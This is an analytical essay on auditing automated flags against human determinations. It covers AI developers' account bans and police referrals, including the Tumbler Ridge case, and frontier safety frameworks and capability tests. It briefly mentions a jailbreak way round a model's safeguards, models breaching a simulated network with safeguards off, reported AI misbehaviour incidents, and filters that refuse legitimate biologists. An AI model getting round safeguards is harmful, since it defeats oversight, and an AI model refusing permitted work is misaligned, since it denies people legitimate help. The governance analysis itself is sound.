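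*Tameside* binds public authorities, so employees of the invented company could not rely on it. But if an English employer dismisses someone, an employment tribunal will ask whether the employer investigated reasonably first. An employer that relied on software without knowing its error rate could find it hard to show that it had.

### An audit programme

An organisation can answer questions about reliability only if it measures it. Each available measure leaves something out.

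| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of flags, decided afresh | Precision | How many breaches the check misses |
| Random sample of passes, decided afresh | Missed breaches, or an upper limit on them | An exact rate, if breaches are rare |
| Planted cases with known answers | Whether the check and its reviewers catch errors of that kind | Errors nobody thought of, or cases where the policy's meaning is in dispute |
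| Override rate | Differences between officers and sudden changes | Whether the overrides were right |
| Appeal-reversal rate | Recurring causes of error among people who appeal | Errors that nobody appealed |
| Random sample of determinations without an appeal | Errors that appeals leave uncorrected | Mistakes that the auditor also makes |

In the earlier example of 100,000 expense claims, the check raised 5,425 flags, of which 8.3% were real breaches. An auditor who examined 400 random flags would expect to find about 33 breaches and could estimate the precision at between roughly 6% and 11%, which is accurate enough to show that most flags are wrong.

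The passes are harder to audit because only 50 of the 94,575 were breaches. An auditor who examined 1,000 of them at random would have a 59% chance of finding none. If the share of breaches among the passes is p, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. A clean sample of 1,000 is therefore weaker evidence than most managers would assume, because it suggests only that at most 0.3% of the passes, or about 280 claims, are breaches.

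A planted case about an invented employee and an invented dinner is safer than an altered file about a real person. The auditor must remove the case before it triggers a warning. The officers should know that the company plants cases, but not which cases are planted.

Appeal reversals are also easy to misread, because neither the share of appeals that succeed nor the share of all decisions reversed measures how many errors appeals correct. Suppose the company issues 1,000 warnings, 50 employees appeal and 30 win. The reversal rate is 60%, but the company has cancelled only 3% of its warnings. An auditor then makes a fresh decision on 100 of the 950 unappealed warnings and finds 18 wrong, which suggests about 171 of the 950 are wrong. Appeals have therefore corrected 30 of about 201 errors, or 15%.

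The ICO draft treats frequent reversals as a possible sign of a fault in the system. Few reversals may also be a bad sign if appeal officers rely on the same faulty data. The regulator also expects employers that automate recruitment to review their tools for bias every month, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026).

Auditors have to start from the written policy. If an auditor had tested South Africa's bank check against the check's own method of counting deposits, it would have scored close to 100%. Auditors should decide each sampled case from the documents before they see the indicator's output, and should send disputes over the policy's meaning to the office responsible for it. That office should also decide in advance what result would make it suspend the check, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad figure afterwards.

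### Costs and lighter controls

These controls take time. Suppose the company's staff spend five minutes on each of the 5,425 flags, an hour on a full record for each of the 450 real breaches, and ten minutes on each of 1,400 audited claims. That comes to about 1,135 hours a year, which at €60 an hour costs about €68,000, or 68 cents per claim. Five minutes may be too short for the difficult flags, and the estimate leaves out appeals, software and training.

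Oversight also has drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. Employees wait longer for an answer, and officers who have to fill in 15 boxes may start copying text from one case to the next. A company with six employees may have nobody independent to hear an appeal, although it could agree to use an outside accountant or lawyer. One benefit of automation, as ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) observes, is that it can base decisions on criteria that an organisation can audit and improve.

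Not every check needs all ten controls. If software flags an unencrypted storage volume and an engineer switches encryption on, nobody has lost anything, so the check doesn't need notice or an appeal. It still needs a link to the current security policy, an owner and the date of its last test. If an expenses system returns a claim because the receipt is missing, the employee can attach one and resubmit the claim within minutes, so a clear message and a named contact are enough, unless the supplier never issued a receipt.

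Controls can also be lighter for a pass than for a flag when the payments are small. A company that automatically pays €12 taxi claims might check one in 500 and accept some losses. It could not treat refusals the same way, because every wrong refusal costs an employee money. An employee whose claim is refused should at least be able to ask a person to review it.

The full set of requirements is justified when a determination can cost someone a job, a benefit or a home, or when the policy's meaning is in dispute. Reviewing only a sample of dismissals would leave some people without a decision-maker, however many cases the company had. A firm that receives two supplier dinners a year probably needs no software, because a manager can read both bills.

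## Indicators and determinations at AI developers

AI developers enforce two kinds of policy that they write themselves. Usage policies bind customers, who can lose their accounts for a breach. Safety frameworks commit the developer to stronger safeguards if a model becomes capable of, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer usually loses little by wrongly banning a customer, but it may have to delay a product if it finds that its model is dangerous. It therefore has a motive to explain away warnings about its models.

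### From a flag to a ban or a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT conversations about violence. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag conversations that show signs of a policy breach. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context and dismiss the flag, pass the conversation on for closer review, or find a breach. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI disables the account and may ban the user's other accounts. The user can appeal. Staff investigate a small number of cases in more depth, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

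The ban and the referral are separate determinations. A ban enforces OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which customers can read, while a referral depends on internal criteria that OpenAI has described only in outline. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report, describes one referral. OpenAI's systems detected messages in which a 25-year-old man described how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. An employee read the messages, OpenAI told the FBI, and a court later gave the man eight years' probation.

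Google has published a more gradual enforcement process for the Gemini API, which other companies use to build on its models. Under the 2025 version of its abuse-monitoring policy, software flags suspicious prompts, and staff may examine repeatedly flagged projects. Google may then email the developer, limit usage, suspend access or, as a last resort, close the account.

OpenAI is also adding consequences that may not need a reviewer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the chat shows signs that someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such endings. Wrongly ending one chat does little harm, because the user can start another. A pause is more serious, and the earlier endings may be poor evidence for it because they could all result from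 the same error. For example, the software might misread five of a crime novelist's chats for the same reason.

OpenAI's age checks work like a rebuttable presumption. The company predicts which users are under 18 and gives them a restricted version of ChatGPT. Misclassified adults have to confirm their age through Persona, a verification company. This is a small burden for most people, but Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI has not said how many adults it misclassifies.

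### 11.4 million bans and 42,000 successful appeals

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users submitted 398,000 appeals, and 42,000 succeeded, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's published figures. The report treats the low success rate as evidence that Anthropic would rather ban 10,000 innocent users than miss one guilty one.

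The figures don't support that conclusion or the opposite one. About 11% of appeals succeeded, and Anthropic reversed roughly 0.4% of its bans, but neither number includes mistaken bans that nobody appealed. If just 1% of the 11 million unappealed bans were wrong, that would be 110,000 mistakes, more than twice as many as appeals corrected. But almost all of those accounts may have belonged to spammers who knew they had no case.

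The volume suggests that software makes most of these decisions. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, and reviewing each one for five minutes would take more than 650 people working eight hours every day.

OpenAI has published less about its bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals of government requests and reports of child exploitation (126,597) for the same six months, but no overall total for bans or appeals. Its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act count restrictions on users. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company classes warnings as suspensions of service, and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. Counting each entry as a suspended user would therefore overestimate how many people had lost access.

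### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, described in a letter to the Canadian government how the company had handled the account of a suspect in a Canadian mass shooting. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers found that it had broken the usage policies but decided not to refer it to the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. Seal (2026), in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack*, reports that about a dozen employees debated the case and some urged the company's leaders to alert police.

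The automated indicator and the first stage of human review therefore both worked. If OpenAI made a mistake, it was in the second determination.

The company required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a referral, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). O’Leary explained the decision slightly differently, writing that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Planning is narrower than risk, because a person can be dangerous without telling a chatbot where and when they will attack. OpenAI seems to have used an explicit plan as a proxy for risk. By the time of the letter, it had made its criteria more flexible, so that reviewers could find a risk even if the user had not discussed the target, means or timing. It still requires an imminent and credible risk, so the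 change is mostly in how staff interpret those words.

It is less clear who made the decision. The Wall Street Journal attributed it to OpenAI's leaders, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. British Columbia, which is suing the company, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police but leadership did not act, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry that experts on the company's legal team make such judgement calls. None of these accounts identifies the person who decided.

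OpenAI had reasons for caution. It told CityNews that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. Mint also describes a Texas teenager who uploaded a map of his school and a photo of himself with a gun, and had ChatGPT role-play a shooting there. OpenAI did not report him, and the employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since. OpenAI faced a similar question in both cases, but someone who knew only the outcomes would call its decision about the teenager sensible and the other a disaster.

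Suppose, for illustration, that missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as sending police to someone harmless. The threshold formula from the supplier dinners then implies that OpenAI should refer any case in which the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%, which is probably much lower than most people would call "credible". But 999 of every 1,000 referrals right at that threshold would be unnecessary. Some of those visits could go badly, and people with violent thoughts might stop discussing them with a system that can direct them to help. These risks are reasons to choose the ratio carefully and in public.

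O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer criteria. OpenAI had revised the criteria several months before the letter, so it could have rechecked accounts it had banned under the old ones. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would apply the new standards retroactively, but the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). After police released Van Rootselaar's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. It promised to improve its detection of banned users who return and to periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

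OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. The Journal's reporting gives a rough baseline of 15 to 30 referrals a year, which makes the new rate at least 25 times the old. OpenAI has not published how many of the people it referred turned out to be dangerous. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, would be a good place to publish that figure.

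Outsiders have had difficulty checking the decision. The minister asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocols, according to The Logic. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, argues that proposals to restrict access to AI don't specify what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). In October the company asked a court to review an order by the province's privacy regulator to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

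On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the logs with narrow redactions. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, but the judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal the logs. Once they are released, outsiders will be able to compare most of the conversations with the standard OpenAI applied.

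### Safety frameworks and who applies them

In a safety framework, the case is a model and the indicators are tests of what it can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, 2025) all separate test results from the finding that a model has reached a dangerous level, as does the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which all three companies signed. The table shows how these versions divide the work.

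| Document | Indicator | Who makes the determination | What a worrying result leads to | Who else can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Automated tests with preset "indicator thresholds" | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Closer investigation | A safety committee of the board |
| Anthropic's policy | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger safeguards, unless Anthropic can show that the model is below the threshold | The board and a trust that appoints some directors |
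| Google DeepMind's framework | "Early warning" tests with alert thresholds | Internal governance bodies | A response plan | Governments, if Google informs them |
| EU code | Model evaluations and other evidence | The company, using criteria it set in advance | Whatever those criteria require | Independent evaluators in most cases, and the EU's AI Office |

A test score alone is not a binding determination under any of these documents. In 2025, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google determined that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

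The companies differ over who bears the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. In effect, the tests created a presumption of danger that Anthropic had to rebut. Under OpenAI's framework, a high score on an automated test led to further investigation, but safeguards were required only after somebody made a finding.

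### What the tests stand for

Developers can't ethically test whether a model would help someone carry out an attack, so they use proxies. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) asks difficult written questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Someone who saw only those scores might expect o3 to make a beginner a competent virologist.

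*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested a similar expectation in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores on written tests were evidently a poor guide to how much the models of that time would help novices in the lab.

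The trial is weaker evidence that the models were safe. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI somewhat lowering a novice's chances or more than doubling them. It also used models that are now well over a year old and tested novices, who are not the people most likely to design a new pathogen.

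In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Anthropic can't measure how often its tests would miss a dangerous model, because nobody has a collection of models known to have enabled novel weapons.

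Cybersecurity is easier to test, because a simulated company network resembles a real one more closely than a written exam resembles a laboratory. OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its top risk rating. Under the 2025 framework, a model could qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and planted no weaknesses. But nobody was defending it, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the institute intended. How much these flaws matter couldn't be determined from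 the 100% score, so the institute's staff had to judge that themselves, and they concluded that the result supported OpenAI's rating.

### Fixed triggers, outside review and published reasons

A company that wanted to avoid the "Critical" rating could have used the same setup error as an excuse to dismiss the result. It could also cite Hong and colleagues whenever a model did well on a biology exam. Because both objections would be partly true, it would be hard to tell when the company was using its discretion to serve its own interests. The gift rule has the same problem if the compliance officer's bonus depends on sales to the supplier.

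If a company commits to stronger safeguards whenever a model scores above 40% on a particular test, its executives can't decide on release day that 43.8% doesn't count. But a fixed trigger makes the proxy binding, with the faults seen in South Africa's bank check. It would apply to a model that answers exam questions well but is no help in a laboratory, and would miss one that is dangerous in a way the test doesn't cover. The company also usually chooses the test and can amend the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked the required safeguards. It argued that a pause by one company would achieve little while competitors continued. That may be right, but the change shows that a company can remove its own trigger unless a law or contract prevents it.

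Outside review doesn't depend on the company's restraint, provided the reviewers are independent of the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, points out that nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit also sit on the company's board. These directors may be conscientious, but they have duties to investors who benefit from a release. The UK institute has no such duties, which makes its December report useful, although the report confirmed a rating that was already unfavourable to OpenAI. Outside reviewers add most when a company has cleared its own model, because that finding serves the company's interests.

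Reviewers with the power to enforce their decisions can also act without giving reasons. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from all users, according to The Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The directive cited unspecified "national security authorities". Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban* (2026) reports. The government lifted the restrictions after less than three weeks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing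 down the problem, so its disagreement is weak evidence that the government overreacted, but without published reasons nobody else could tell whether it had.

OpenAI has accepted the case for publishing evidence, at least about its models. In September 2026 it promised to report incidents of AI misbehaviour more systematically, arguing that decisions on AI development need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves" (The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). It was less open about Tumbler Ridge, fighting to keep the logs sealed. Published reasons are also easy to write after the fact. They are more convincing if the company stated before testing which results would change its mind, because readers can then check whether it moved the threshold.

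It is probably best to make the indicator binding in one direction only. A worrying score would trigger stronger safeguards immediately, and removing them would require a reasoned determination reviewed by outside experts. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 came close to this, except that Anthropic itself would have decided whether its own evidence was good enough to avoid the safeguards. Outside experts would also have to approve the tests and thresholds in advance, because a company that expects to be bound by a score has a reason to choose an easy test.

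A false alarm under this arrangement would delay some products and inconvenience some legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions a stricter filter refuses. The delay need not be long. The Associated Press reports that a 2026 US executive order set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A month's delay is a substantial but temporary setback for a company racing its competitors, while a model that can help design a new pathogen could do permanent harm in less than a month.
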